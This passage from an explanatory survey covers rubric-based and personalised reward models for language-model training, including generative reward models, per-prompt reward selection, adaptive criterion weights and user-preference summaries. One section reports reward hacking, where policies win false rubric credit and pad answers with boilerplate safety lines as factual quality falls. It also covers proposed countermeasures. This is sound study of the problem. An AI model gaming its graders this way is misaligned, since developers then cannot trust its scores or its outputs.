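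People can check the grading instead of writing the criteria. For *R2-Write* (2026), three experts reviewed how judge models graded 100 creative pieces and reports, and agreed with 90.3% of the grades. The experts saw each judge's scores and reasoning before giving their own opinion, which may have swayed them, as GPT-4's suggestions swayed the crowdworkers who labelled themes.

*Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) uses experts' writing to check its rubrics. A language model repeatedly revised the instructions for the rubrics so that they would score experts' scientific writing above a model's. On papers held out from this process, the model's writing scored 4.2 points higher on average under the first rubrics, but the experts' writing scored 2.76 points higher after five revisions. However, the revised rubrics also rewarded sections that read like miniature papers.

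### Reward models that write their own principles

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling*, describe how the generative reward model DeepSeek-GRM scores answers:

1. prompt + answers → principles
2. prompt + answers + principles → written critique
3. critique → a score from 1 to 10 for each answer

The model is given the answers before it writes the principles, so it can address a mistake that no one anticipated. But it can also choose principles that justify an initial preference, which is why the annotators for *RubricBench* never saw the answers.

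In early tests, principles helped only if they were good. On a set of difficult chat comparisons, GPT-4o scored 76.1% with no principles, 75.9% with its own, and 77.8% with principles that had already led to correct verdicts. The weaker Gemma 2 27B scored 59.1%, 64.0% and 68.0% in the same three conditions.

Liu and colleagues therefore trained Gemma 2 27B to write better principles, using answers with known preference labels. They first had models write principles, critiques and scores, and discarded attempts whose scores contradicted the label. They also dropped prompts on which every attempt was correct, because these were too easy. The reward model then learned from the remaining examples and went through reinforcement learning with this reward:

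+1 if the best-labelled answer gets the highest score, and −1 otherwise

When there was only one answer, its score had to match the label exactly. Human judgement enters only through the labels in the preference data, and no one writes or checks the principles. With two answers, a bad principle can therefore earn +1 by chance. Training discourages such principles only if they lead to wrong verdicts often enough.

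Running the reward model several times on the same answers and adding up the scores improves accuracy. Suppose three runs score two answers 7 and 8, then 8 and 5, then 7 and 6. The second answer scores higher in the first run, but the first answer has the higher total, 22 to 19. Another reward model can improve the result by discarding the runs that look least reliable.

DeepSeek-GRM averaged 69.9% over four benchmarks with one run, 71.0% with 32 runs, and 72.8% when it kept only the half of the 32 that looked best. Without principles, its single-run score fell to 67.5%. A Bradley–Terry reward model trained on comparable data averaged 68.6%, but it did better than DeepSeek-GRM on questions with a correct answer (66.7% against 59.8%). *MetaRubric* (2026) reviews later work that trains the rubric-writing model together with the policy or the judge.

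### Choosing a reward for each prompt

Some tasks do not need a judge's opinion at all, because a program can check a maths answer or run a piece of code. Feng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RLAR*, have a language model decide how to score each prompt. The system starts with one general reward model in its library and follows these steps:

1. GPT-5 reads the prompt, the answer and a reference answer, and decides whether any tool in the library can score the answer.
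2. If one can, GPT-5 selects it.
3. If none can, GPT-5 either downloads a specialised reward model from the Hugging Face website or writes a checking program.
4. If the new tool passes a set of tests, it joins the library.

No human chooses or approves the tools. Human judgement enters only indirectly, through the data used to train the downloaded reward models and through the reference answers, some of which GPT-5 supplied.

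Feng and colleagues trained two policies on a mixture of maths, code, translation and conversation. They compared RLAR with a single reward model, with GPT-5 as the judge for everything, and with rewards that people had chosen for each type of task:

| Reward | Llama 3.1 8B, average score | Qwen3 8B, average score |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 37.8 | 29.1 |
| One Skywork reward model | 23.5 | 29.3 |
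| GPT-5 as judge | 39.9 | 45.9 |
| Rewards chosen by people | 33.6 | 44.4 |
| RLAR | 41.7 | 47.2 |

About four-fifths of RLAR's 18-point gain on Qwen came from maths. Much of the maths gain may come from learning the required answer format. On one set of school maths problems, Qwen's score rose from 32.0% to 93.7% with RLAR but fell to zero with each of three ordinary reward models, because Qwen learned to present every answer in the format that a different maths dataset required.

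Training with GPT-5 as the only judge produced answers 43% to 48% longer than RLAR's. Since GPT-5 graded the conversations and part of the translation results, the scores for those tasks favour whichever method best suits GPT-5. The people's rewards are also a weak baseline on Llama, where training with them made the policy worse.

A separate experiment tested only the choice of reward model. For each of 400 test items, a language model chose one of 50 existing reward models to score it. Choosing at random gave 78.4% accuracy, and always using the best single model gave 87.2%. GPT-5.1's choices reached 90.4%, while a perfect chooser would have reached 93.5%. Averaging all 50 models' scores gave only 51.5%. One weakness is that RLAR relies on developers' published descriptions of their reward models, and those descriptions may be outdated or exaggerated.

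### Giving more weight to neglected criteria

A weighted sum lets an answer make up for failing the most important criterion by doing well on easier ones. *Focal Reward* describes a prompt that asked for first-person role play, where a fluent, detailed answer ignored that instruction but still scored highly under fixed weights. With ten equally weighted criteria, an answer that failed only this one could score 90%.

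Leaving out a small constant, the method's rule for updating the weights during training is

new weight ∝ old weight × (1 − P)²

where P measures how well the policy's current answers meet the criterion, from 0 to 1, with better-rewarded answers counting for more. Suppose two criteria start with equal weights, and P is 0.9 for fluency and 0.3 for staying in the first person. The factors are 0.01 and 0.49, so the first-person criterion gets 98% of their combined weight.

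On general prompts, Qwen2.5-7B's results were as follows. Hard criteria are those on which the untrained policy averaged below 5 out of 10:

| | Before training | Fixed weights | *Focal Reward* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score, all criteria | 8.21 | 8.48 | 8.52 |
| Average score, hard criteria | 3.24 | 5.24 | 5.71 |
| Pass rate, hard criteria | – | 39.2% | 47.4% |
| Pass rate, easy criteria | – | 88.6% | 88.2% |
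| Average answer length | 463 | 1,351 | 1,083 |

The overall average barely changed, because most criteria were easy. Across six benchmarks, the method beat the best fixed-weight alternative by 1.4 to 2.5 points on average, depending on the policy. Continually updating the weights seems to matter, since the average on the four general benchmarks was 48.6 with updating and 46.0, about the same as with ordinary fixed weights, when the weights stayed at their initial adjusted values.

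People play no part in setting the new weights, which could be risky. Responses may keep scoring badly on a criterion only because it is badly written or the judge misreads it, and the formula would then give that criterion more and more weight.

### Meeting the letter of the rubric

The main objection to rubric rewards is that models can overoptimise them, either because the judge awards undeserved points or because the rubric leaves out something important. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) measured both problems in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on medical and science prompts with AI-written rubrics, using either GPT-4o mini or the more accurate GPT-OSS-120B as judge. A panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 then checked the results.

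To detect false credit, they looked at criteria that the training judge had just begun to mark as met:

exploitation rate = weight of new credits that all three panel models reject / weight of all new credits

With GPT-4o mini as judge, the rate rose during training from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With GPT-OSS-120B as judge, it did not rise and stayed between 15% and 28%. On HealthBench, the policy trained with GPT-4o mini peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its improvement by step 450, while the policy trained with GPT-OSS-120B kept improving.

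The two judges made the same kinds of mistake. Of 53,447 false credits, 36% were for criteria that an answer met only in part, as in the bicarbonate example. Another 35% were for things the answer implied but never said, and 29% were for content that was only related to what the criterion required.

Training with a better judge, GPT-OSS-120B, did not solve the second problem. The panel of three models preferred the trained policy's medical answers on 85.8% of prompts when it used the rubrics, but preferred the original policy's answers on 78.4% when it did not. On a seven-point scale, training raised completeness by 1.07 but lowered factual correctness by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91.

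This may be because criteria that reward an answer for including something carried 90.2% of the rubrics' weight, while criteria that check for errors or unwanted content carried only 8.6%. It is easier to list the facts an answer should include than all the ways it could go wrong. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) notes that a policy can meet many safety criteria by adding a stock line about consulting a doctor. HealthBench's physicians did somewhat better, but criteria that reward including something still carried 76% of the weight in their rubrics.

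This evidence comes from AI judges, and Mahmoud and colleagues ran each training set-up only once. Judges without a rubric might also undervalue thorough medical answers. However, the trained policies made more incorrect claims as their answers grew longer, so the judges' preferences probably don't fully explain the decline.

### Proposed remedies

Using a stronger judge is the most direct remedy for false credit. In medicine, it cut the loss in overall quality from 2.26 points to 0.95. Developers who cannot afford a stronger judge can stop training earlier, but they cannot use the training judge's own scores to decide when, because those scores keep rising after real quality has peaked.

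Mahmoud and colleagues propose a signal that needs no judge. The policy writes answers with the rubric in its prompt, and the developer measures how likely it would be to write the same answers without the rubric:

gap = average log-probability without the rubric − average log-probability with it

The gap moves towards zero as the policy learns to meet the rubric's criteria without being prompted. In all four main runs, the gap peaked within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's scores. It can help decide when to stop training, but it does not fix a bad rubric.

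*Rubric Dropout* (2026) randomly omits some rubric criteria at every training step, so training does not keep optimising the policy for the same list. This may make the policy less likely to rely on a few easy points. But dropping criteria cannot penalise a flaw that the full rubric does not cover. *RubricArmor* (2026) instead tries to find and repair defects in the rubrics before training starts.

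Writing criteria about what to avoid requires predicting the policy's mistakes. When Gunjal and colleagues removed the AI-written pitfall criteria, the HealthBench score stayed at 37.2%. They suggest that the AI's predictions were too vague to be useful.

*MetaRubric* revises the rubric during training, using mistakes the policy has made. It tests revised criteria on the original answers and on altered versions of them, adjusts the weights of groups of criteria, and tries to preserve what the original rubric was meant to require. It also aims to reduce "vacuous credit", where judges reward empty assurances and generic safety advice when the required content is missing. An answer must contain that content and support it to earn credit.

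When part of a task has a checkable answer, developers can combine a rubric with an automatic check. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) describes work in which combining automatic checks for closed questions with rubrics for open ones worked better than using either alone.

### Graders that customers define

In 2025, OpenAI's *Fine-tuning updates* announced that verified organisations could train the reasoning model o4-mini with their own graders, which score each answer from 0 to 1. According to OpenAI, a grader can look for exact text, measure similarity to a reference answer, run Python code or use a judge model. Customers can combine several of these methods, so they could build a weighted rubric.

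OpenAI is closing this service. OpenAI's *Reinforcement fine-tuning* guide says that new users can no longer join. Existing customers can start training jobs only until January 6, 2027, according to a notice quoted in the forum post *OpenAI’s self-serve fine-tuning availability*. Models they have already trained will keep working until OpenAI retires the underlying models.

Microsoft's *reinforcement fine tuning* page still lists the method as generally available for o4-mini and available by invitation for GPT-5. In April, Microsoft (2026) added three GPT-4.1 models that customers can use as graders. Developers who train open-weight models themselves can use any reward they like.

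OpenAI's *Reinforcement fine-tuning use cases* recommends the method for clear tasks with verifiable answers, and the main guide adds that expert graders should agree. The bicarbonate question might qualify, but the poem would not. The choice between a short and a detailed laptop answer would not qualify either, unless the grader knew which one the user wanted.

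## Learning a user's preferences as a few numbers

The most direct way to fit a reward to each user is to train a separate model for each one, but this takes more choices than most people will make. In *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues, 2025), separate models needed about 25 times as many choices per user as a method that shares most of its parameters between users. The shared method uses a large population's choices to learn which qualities people care about, so a new user's choices only have to determine how much that user cares about each quality.

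### Shared features and personal weights

The reward for user u is

r_u(x, y) = w_u · φ(x, y)

Here φ(x, y) is a short list of numbers, the reward features, that describe answer y to prompt x. The list w_u holds one weight per feature, and the dot means the model multiplies each feature by its weight and adds the results. All users share φ, but each has their own w_u.

Suppose the features are length and warmth, and a user who likes short, warm answers has weights of −1.2 and 0.5. The population's average weights are 0.3 and 0.5. Two answers then compare as follows:

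| | Length | Warmth | Reward for this user | Reward with average weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First answer | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.21 | 0.51 |
| Second answer | 0.8 | 0.4 | −0.76 | 0.44 |
| Difference | −0.6 | 0.5 | 0.97 | 0.07 |
| Chance of choosing the first | | | 73% | 52% |

With the average weights, the pair looks almost like a coin toss, although this user has a clear preference.

To find a new user's weights, the developer keeps φ frozen and works with the differences between answers. For this pair,

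P(first beats second) = σ(−0.6 × w₁ + 0.5 × w₂)

This is ordinary logistic regression, the standard way to predict a yes-or-no outcome from measured quantities. The feature differences are the inputs, the user's choice is the outcome, and the weights are the coefficients. The loss is convex, so training cannot get stuck in a poor solution, and there is only one weight to learn per feature.

Suppose the developer starts from the average weights and the user picks the first answer. A training step with a step size of 1 adds (1 − 0.52) × (−0.6, 0.5), which moves the weights from (0.3, 0.5) to about (0.01, 0.74). Because the first answer was shorter and warmer, the update shifts the weights toward both qualities. A pair in which the shorter answer is the colder one would help show how much each quality matters to the user. With only one choice to fit, the loss would keep falling as the weights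 grew, so Shenfeld and colleagues penalize large weights.

### Learning the features

In *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features*, Barreto and colleagues at Google DeepMind learned φ from the same kind of preference pairs as an ordinary reward model, except that each pair included a code for the rater who judged it, which need not identify the person. They replaced the last layer of a 2-billion-parameter language model with several outputs, one per feature, and trained the network together with every rater's weights. Nobody has to name the features, and raters don't have to explain their choices.

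Personal weights clearly improved predictions only when the raters had been kept apart during training. Barreto and colleagues fitted weights for new users from ten choices each. Using the features inside an ordinary reward model, they predicted 62.9% of new users' choices, about the same as the 62.6% that the ordinary reward model predicted without personal weights. Using 32 features learned from separate raters, they predicted 70.5%.

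This first stage is harder than fitting one new user because the features and weights are both unknown and are multiplied together. Shenfeld and colleagues found that results varied widely between runs unless training started from the main patterns in the table of users' choices.

A developer also has to decide how many raters to recruit and how many labels to ask of each. Barreto and colleagues show that with m raters giving n labels each, the gap between performance in training and on new users is at most roughly proportional to

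√[(variation within raters / n + variation between raters) / m]

Adding raters shrinks both terms of the bound, but adding labels per rater shrinks only the first, so some error remains however many labels each rater gives. For a fixed number of labels, the bound is lowest when every label comes from a different person. But the bound doesn't show that the model will learn good features this way, and a rater's weights are hard to estimate from a single choice.

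### Factorisation, mixtures and hidden variables

*LoRe* (Bose, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) reaches almost the same formula from recommender systems. A table of rewards with a row for each of 1,000 users and a column for each of 10,000 answers has 10 million entries, but each user supplies only a few comparisons. If ten features explain everyone's tastes, ten weights per user and ten features per answer are enough to fill in the table, which is 110,000 numbers in total. This is called a low-rank factorisation. A language model can write endless different answers, so a network computes their features instead of storing them.

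Bose and colleagues require each user's weights to be at least zero and to add up to 1. The user in the example has a weight of −1.2 on length, so the model could not represent that user's preferences unless it also had a feature for brevity. The restriction probably helps when a user has made very few choices, since it rules out extreme weights.

PAL, another method, assumes that each user has an ideal answer and likes other answers less the further they are from it. As Bose and colleagues describe one version, a user's ideal point is a mixture of a few typical users' ideal points:

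reward = −(distance from the answer to the user's ideal point)²

This lets someone prefer two paragraphs to either three lines or a full page. A weighted sum can't represent that preference if its only relevant feature is length, although a learned φ could include a feature for being close to medium length. PAL assumes that new users fall somewhere among the typical ones.

Variational preference learning (VPL) drops the weighted sum. Poddar, Wan and colleagues (2024), in *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning*, train an encoder, a network that reads several of a user's choices and estimates a hidden variable z. The reward model then takes z as an extra input. Training maximises

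log-probability of the user's choices − KL divergence of the estimate of z from a standard distribution

The second term discourages the encoder from giving every user an unrelated code. Because the encoder outputs a range of plausible values for a user's code, z, the developer can see how uncertain the estimate is and choose questions that narrow the range.

The hidden variable can change the reward in any way the network can learn, but the encoder needs training data grouped by annotator and a fixed number of choices from each new user. *Steerable Pluralistic Policy Alignment from Anonymized Crowd Feedback* (2026) proposes a method that learns from anonymised labels and accepts any number of choices.

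Poddar and colleagues also point out that comparisons don't fix the scale of each user's reward. Doubling the weights in the example to (−2.4, 1.0) raises the chance of choosing the first answer from 73% to 87%. A user with the same tastes who chooses more consistently therefore gets larger rewards, and a policy trained on all users' rewards together would respond more to that user. Poddar and colleagues use a classifier's predictions on pairs to keep rewards within the same bounds for all users.

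### Experts that people can read

A model can predict preferences accurately even if its features have no clear meaning. If a developer replaced length and warmth with their sum and their difference, and changed the example user's weights to −0.35 and −0.85, every prediction would stay the same, so training does not favor the more readable features.

Wang, Mu and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability Is Not Just a Tax*, try to give it one. They use a mixture of experts, in which several small reward functions score the answer and a router sets their weights after reading the prompt:

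r(x, y) = π₁(x) r₁(x, y) + … + π_K(x) r_K(x, y)

Conventional training spread the weight almost evenly over experts that behaved alike. Wang and colleagues added penalties that push the router to rely on a few experts for each prompt but use all of them across many prompts, and that push the experts to give different scores. They call the result a sparse mixture. To personalise it, they freeze the experts and adjust only the router.

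They tested this on a dataset in which the better answer depends on a stated quality, such as humour or scientific rigour. They removed the statement, gave the model 50 choices that followed one quality, and measured how well it predicted others. The figures are averages over seven qualities:

| Base reward model and training data | Conventional experts, before and after | Sparse experts, before and after |
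|---|---|---|
| Llama 3B, 700,000 mixed pairs | 43.9% → 53.5% | 46.3% → 72.1% |
| Qwen 8B, 700,000 mixed pairs | 44.4% → 65.9% | 44.1% → 80.2% |
| Llama 3B, LMArena votes | 62.3% → 78.7% | 57.4% → 79.2% |

Sparse experts had a large advantage on the mixed pairs but almost none on the LMArena votes. Each "user" in these tests was also a single quality rather than a person. On five simulated users whose tastes combined several qualities, sparse experts gained only 2.5 points from 50 choices, reaching 94.1%, while an ordinary reward model with no personalisation scored 92.4%.

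The experts are only partly interpretable. A language model wrote a description of each expert based on the 20 prompts that most strongly activated it, such as "asks to solve a competitive mathematics problem". Since the router sees only the prompt, these descriptions identify the questions an expert handles, not what it rewards in an answer. The correlation between the descriptions and the router's weights averaged 0.38. When the model adapted to a preference for innovative answers, the expert for questions with a factual error or an absurd premise gained the most weight. A user who inspected those weights would learn little about why some answers score higher than others.

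### How many choices a user has to make

Barreto and colleagues tested their method on 500 simulated users who had played no part in training. The ordinary reward model's accuracy was 62.6%:

| Choices from each new user | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 1 | 54.8% |
| 3 | 57.5% |
| 5 | 58.9% |
| 10 | 70.5% |
| 30 | 76.6% |
| 50 | 77.7% |
| 90 | 79.0% |

Personalising made predictions worse when it was based on five or fewer choices from a user. Each simulated user liked or disliked 13 qualities, and many combinations of likes and dislikes could explain the same five choices. A developer could avoid this problem by starting from the average weights and adjusting them only as evidence accumulates.

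Tastes that vary in fewer ways take fewer choices to learn. Shenfeld and colleagues' simulated users each had two traits, drawn from seven pairs of opposites such as brief or wordy. Their method scored 77% after 5 choices, 83% after 10 and 85% after 20. VPL scored 78%, 80% and 80%, so it gained little from the later choices, and PAL rose only from 56% to 61%. The paper describes these scores as win rates over the starting model's answers in one place and as ranking accuracy in another, but 50% means no benefit in both cases. Sparse experts gained about 14 points from 5 choices and levelled off at around 100 choices.

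Choosing questions carefully also reduces how many a user must answer. Shenfeld and colleagues pick the pair of responses whose difference in reward for the user is most uncertain, given the user's choices so far. Fifteen pairs chosen this way worked as well as more than 40 random ones. Adding features increases the number of answers needed, because each feature adds a weight to estimate. With 40 choices per user, they found little benefit beyond six features.

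Bose and colleagues tested new users who were real people as well as simulated ones. PRISM, one of their datasets, records the preferences of 1,500 people in 75 countries:

| New users | Choices from each | One shared reward | Personal weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated, with very diverse tastes | 9 | 86.4% | 93.3% |
| Real, comparing summaries of Reddit posts | 50 | 64.3% | 66.7% |
| Real, in PRISM | about 4 | 61.0% | 71.0% |

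The PRISM gain is surprisingly large for four choices. It might come partly from better shared features. Bose and colleagues could have checked this by giving every user the same average weights. The comparison can also depend heavily on the shared model. On Reddit, when each existing user supplied 100 training pairs instead of 150, the shared reward's accuracy fell to 60.0%, while personal weights still reached 66.2%.

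### Where AI feedback comes in

AI feedback mostly shapes the part of the model that users share. Its simplest use is to label the ordinary preference pairs used to train that part. For example, the Qwen model in the sparse-expert experiments is a Skywork-Reward-V2 model, trained on millions of pairs that AI judges had labelled or filtered.

AI can also supply the features. In one of Poddar and colleagues' tests, GPT-4 scored every answer for helpfulness, honesty, truthfulness and instruction following, and each of four raters followed one of those scores. Shenfeld and colleagues used GPT-4 to name the features after training had found them. GPT-4 compared the highest- and lowest-scoring answers on each feature and produced labels such as "Informal vs. Formal".

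The most common use of language models in this work is to simulate users. Shenfeld and colleagues' method needs many people to judge the same pairs of answers so that it can separate a person's taste from the quality of the answers. In the PRISM dataset, participants wrote their own prompts, so their judgements do not overlap. The researchers therefore had language models play the participants, producing 50 judgements per prompt. For their other dataset, a language model played all 84 users.

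A user's weights can correct some errors in the shared part but not others. If AI judges overvalue length, a user who dislikes long answers can still get a negative weight on length. But if none of the simulated users cared whether an answer warned them before a risky step, the model may never learn a feature for such warnings, and it then couldn't learn a real user's preference for them from any number of choices.

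### Simulated users and real ones

Simulated users are usually more consistent than people. The simulated users in Barreto and colleagues' experiment always choose the answer that scores higher on their 13 qualities. Bose and colleagues' simulated users compare the best and worst of eight answers, so they never have to choose between two answers of nearly equal quality. Real participants in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* repeated only 68% of their choices after three days, which suggests that about one label in five was wrong.

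If a model predicts a user's settled preference with accuracy a, and one recorded choice in five is wrong, its measured accuracy is

0.8 × a + 0.2 × (1 − a)

A 20% error rate in users' choices would lower the personalised reward's accuracy for simulated users from 93.3% to 76.0% and the shared reward's from 86.4% to 71.8%, cutting the benefit of personalisation from 6.9 points to 4.2. Fitting the weights would also take more choices. By the formula in *CoAct*, a label with a 20% error rate is worth (1 − 0.4)² = 0.36 of a clean label, so a real user would have to make about 28 choices to match ten from a perfectly consistent user.

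Inconsistency would thus explain much of the difference between the simulated and real results, but perhaps not all of it, since accuracy on real users was only 67% to 71%. Real people may also care about qualities missing from the simulations, or want different things on different topics.

Some simulations may instead understate the benefit of personalisation. Barreto and colleagues used existing reward models as stand-ins for users, and each one reflected the average opinion of many people. They expect personalisation to help more with real individuals, whose tastes differ more than these averages do. The 10-point gain on PRISM fits that expectation better than the 2.4-point gain on Reddit summaries.

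Shenfeld and colleagues tested whether features learned entirely from role-played users transfer to real people. They asked 28 volunteers to make 15 choices each. The volunteers then compared GPT-4o's standard answers with personalised versions, without being told that the test had changed, and preferred the personalised ones 67% of the time (95% confidence interval 57% to 77%). Features from simulated users can therefore be useful to real ones. However, no volunteer saw answers tailored to somebody else, so it is unclear how much of the gain was personal, and some of it may have come from changes that most people would like.

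### Adapting without fitting weights

Instead of running the regression, a developer could put a user's past choices directly into a model's input. The model would then predict the next choice "in context", without changing its parameters. Sun, Xu and Wei (2026) prove in *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* that this can fail when the input contains only which answer the user chose.

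The proof assumes that users follow the Bradley–Terry model with rewards of the form w · φ, and that φ is already known. The model is a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, but with a single layer and a simplified "linear" form of attention. Coding a choice of the first answer as +1 and of the second as −1, it can only compute

estimated weights = U × average of (choice × feature difference)

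where U is a matrix that training fixes in advance. For some populations, the predictions remain wrong for some users even with unlimited training data and unlimited choices from the user.

Once a user nearly always picks the answer a feature favors, a larger weight barely changes the average. If one feature always differs by 1 between the answers, a user with a weight of 2 produces an average of 0.76, and a user with a weight of 4 produces 0.96. Doubling the weight raises the average by only about a quarter, so no single multiplier recovers both weights. With two such features, a user with weights of 4 and 1 produces averages of 0.95 and 0.04, which makes the second preference look much weaker relative to the first than it is.

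Logistic regression learns from the same choices without this problem because it has no fixed multiplier. It searches for the weights at which

average of (choice × difference) = average of (expected choice × difference)

The expected choice depends on the weights through the same saturating curve, so the search undoes the distortion separately for each user. If there are many choices and the feature differences vary in every direction, only one set of weights satisfies the equation. Yes-or-no comparisons therefore contain enough information, because users pick the better-scoring answer more often when their preference is stronger. Sun and colleagues prove their theorem only for the one-layer model, but they describe adaptation from such labels as "fundamentally impossible, even with expressive transformer architectures".

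They also trained the small language model GPT-2 on the task and found a similar pattern. The new users in this simulation came either from the same population as the training users or from a different one:

| Model and input | Same population | Different population |
|---|---|---|
| One layer, choices only | 93.6% | 78.3% |
| One layer, choices and response times | 87.8% | 89.1% |
| GPT-2, choices only | 92.5% | 69.4% |
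| GPT-2, choices and response times | 90.5% | 87.5% |

GPT-2 may have done worse on the different population simply because networks can do badly on data unlike their training data. The theorem does not apply to VPL's encoder, which is not linear either, but the encoder also has to interpret a user's choices in one pass, and that may be why it stopped improving after ten choices. Large language models can also struggle with this task. When Barreto and colleagues put ten of a simulated user's choices in the prompt, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, both from 2024, predicted the user's next choice no better than chance. The simulated users had unusual tastes, such as liking or disliking adverbs.

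The signal that restores in-context adaptation in Sun and colleagues' theory is response time. They assume that evidence for one answer builds up at a rate equal to the reward gap, with random noise, until it reaches a threshold. People then decide faster when the gap is larger, and

reward gap = ½ × average choice / average response time

In the model's units, the average time is 0.19 for a gap of 2 and 0.12 for a gap of 4. Dividing by this average time cancels the saturation exactly, so a fixed U can recover any user's weights.

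The averages have to come from several people who share the same weights and judge the same pair, so a single new user who answers each question once cannot supply them. For this reason, Sun and colleagues treated a small group as one new type of user in their test with real people, which used 42 participants' choices between gambles on snack foods. Response times raised accuracy from 63.1% to 70.5% with 16 choices as input, and from 58.1% to 60.5% with four.

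Response times would be harder to interpret for a chatbot's answers, because a full page takes longer to read than three lines regardless of which the user prefers, and people get interrupted. Sun and colleagues accept that response times may be hard to collect and suggest looking for other signals. A developer who can run a small regression for each user does not need response times.

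## Describing a user in words for a judge model to apply

A user profile can also be a short piece of text. A language model reads what a person has chosen or written and describes their preferences, and a reward model or judge model then scores new answers with that description in its input. The score is still r(x, y, u), but u is now a phrase such as "prefers brief, practical answers" instead of a list of weights.

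A text description of a user has some practical advantages over a numerical user model. Developers can build it from ordinary conversations as well as preference pairs and move it from one model to another, and users can read it. But the language model usually has to guess why a user preferred one answer to another, which could be for its content, tone, format or length. Ryan, Shaikh and colleagues (2025) call this problem "preference attribution" in *SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs*.

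### Training the summary writer

A language model that is simply asked to summarize a user's preferences can describe the wrong ones. *Learning to summarize user information for personalized reinforcement learning from human feedback* gives an example with simulated users, half of whom prefer to talk about cats and half about dogs. An untrained model wrote that one user "prefers short, factual information and tends to reject detailed anecdotes", although that user's preference depended only on the animal.

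The paper's method, Preference Learning Using Summarization (PLUS), trains the summary writer on whether its summaries help to predict the user's choices:

1. A 3-billion-parameter language model writes a summary, z, of the user's history.
2. A reward model takes z as an extra input and scores two answers that the same user has compared.
3. The summary writer gets a reward of log σ(r(chosen, z) − r(rejected, z)).
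4. The reward model trains on the same comparisons, and the cycle repeats.

The reward is the negative of the standard Bradley–Terry loss, so it is higher when a summary leads the model to score the chosen answer further above the rejected one. *RLPF* (2024) had already trained a summary writer by rewarding summaries that led to correct predictions, but the model making those predictions was frozen. PLUS trains both models, and each keeps adapting to the other.

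The table shows how often a small reward model predicted the user's choice. In the first two columns, the simulated users cared about helpfulness or honesty, or about some subset of four qualities. In the third, training covered only cat and dog lovers, and the test users preferred rabbits or birds. PRISM contains real people:

| What the reward model had about the user | Two types of user | Four qualities | New animals | PRISM |
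|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 58.1% | 53.5% | 49.5% | 59.8% |
| VPL's hidden variable | 58.4% | 54.2% | 44.8% | 60.4% |
| Past choices, not summarised | 59.6% | 57.2% | 72.5% | 60.1% |
| Untrained summary | 59.9% | 56.9% | 85.8% | 61.3% |
| PLUS summary | 69.4% | 62.1% | 93.7% | 62.9% |
| True or self-reported preferences | 69.1% | 70.6% | 100% | 62.6% |

With two types of user, PLUS did as well as a reward model that was given each user's true preference. Training the summarizer mattered more than its size. When GPT-4o wrote the summaries for a larger, 3-billion-parameter reward model, accuracy was only 59.3%. PLUS also doesn't need preference pairs in the user's history. It still reached 68.3% accuracy when given only the answers that users had chosen, presented as past conversations.

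The animal test suggests that the summary writer learned the general skill of naming what the user likes. VPL did no better than chance on that test, probably because training had only required its hidden variable to separate cats from dogs. The PLUS figure is uncertain by about 10 points either way, since it comes from three training runs.

Results for real people were much weaker. In the PRISM column, PLUS gained only 3 points on new conversations with participants whose earlier conversations were in the training data. The paper reports that PLUS and the other personalised reward models predicted poorly for participants who were not in the training data.

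The summaries did help one stronger judge, GPT-4o. Adding them to the prompt raised its accuracy for new PRISM participants from 65.9% to 72.1%, while GPT-4.1 stayed at 74.4%. On controversial questions from known participants, GPT-4o rose from 52.2% to 73.0% and GPT-4.1 from 69.1% to 72.3%. GPT-4.1 may have gained less because the summaries mostly conveyed what PRISM participants like in general, such as balanced and detailed answers, which it could already predict. Using the same summary for every participant would test this.

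In the paper's best-known result, GPT-4o's answers with the PLUS summary beat its default answers 72% of the time. A reward model, rather than the participants, judged the answers, using the importance participants had assigned in a survey to qualities such as factuality and creativity. A reward model given the same ratings predicted only 62.6% of participants' actual choices, so the 72% figure is weak evidence that they would have preferred the personalised answers.

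### A rubric for one user and one question

A PLUS summary stays the same whatever the user asks next. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *P-GenRM*, instead have a generative reward model rewrite the description for each question, since the same person may want brevity while driving and more expressive answers at other times. P-GenRM works as follows:

1. It receives the question, the candidate answers, three of the user's past choices and any wishes the user has stated.
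2. It writes a persona, which describes the user and what they probably want in this situation.
3. It turns the persona into a rubric with weights.
4. It grades each answer against the rubric and adds up the score.

For one PRISM participant, the rubrics for "Can you recommend music?" and "Are people really responsible for their immoral actions?" were:

| Criterion | Music | Moral responsibility |
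|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 30 | 30 |
| Factual accuracy | 20 | 25 |
| Clear writing | 15 | 20 |
| Creativity or depth | 10 | – |
| Range of ideas | 10 | – |
| Philosophical openness | – | 15 |
| Values | 10 | 5 |
| Safety | 5 | 5 |

The rubrics do adapt, but the three heaviest criteria are the same, in the same order, and would suit most users.

In the first of three training stages, OpenAI's o3 writes example personas, rubrics and scores, and P-GenRM learns to imitate a filtered set of these examples. This stage raised the accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B from 56.4% to 66.8% on Chatbot Arena data and from 52.0% to 57.1% on PRISM.

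Reinforcement learning follows, with the user's stated wishes removed from the input. The reward is

0.5 × (how well the reasoning covers the user's wishes) + 1 × (whether the chosen answer scores higher)

A judge model that is given the user's wishes provides the first term, a score from 0 to 1. If the user stated none, a language model infers some from their choices. P-GenRM thus learns to infer from behaviour what a user would have asked for. Accuracy rose to 71.1% and 63.8% on the two datasets, and was about a point lower on each without the first term.

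The last stage gradually adds harder pairs and drops the first term to give the model more freedom in how it reasons. The final figures were 72.7% and 65.3%.

### Averaging over rubrics and over similar users

One persona is one guess, so P-GenRM can write several and average the resulting scores. It can also borrow from other people. Zhang and colleagues group the descriptions of users into 50 clusters, place the current user in the nearest one, and find the most similar users. P-GenRM then scores the same answers as if for each of them:

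final score = average over the user's own rubrics + average over similar users' rubrics

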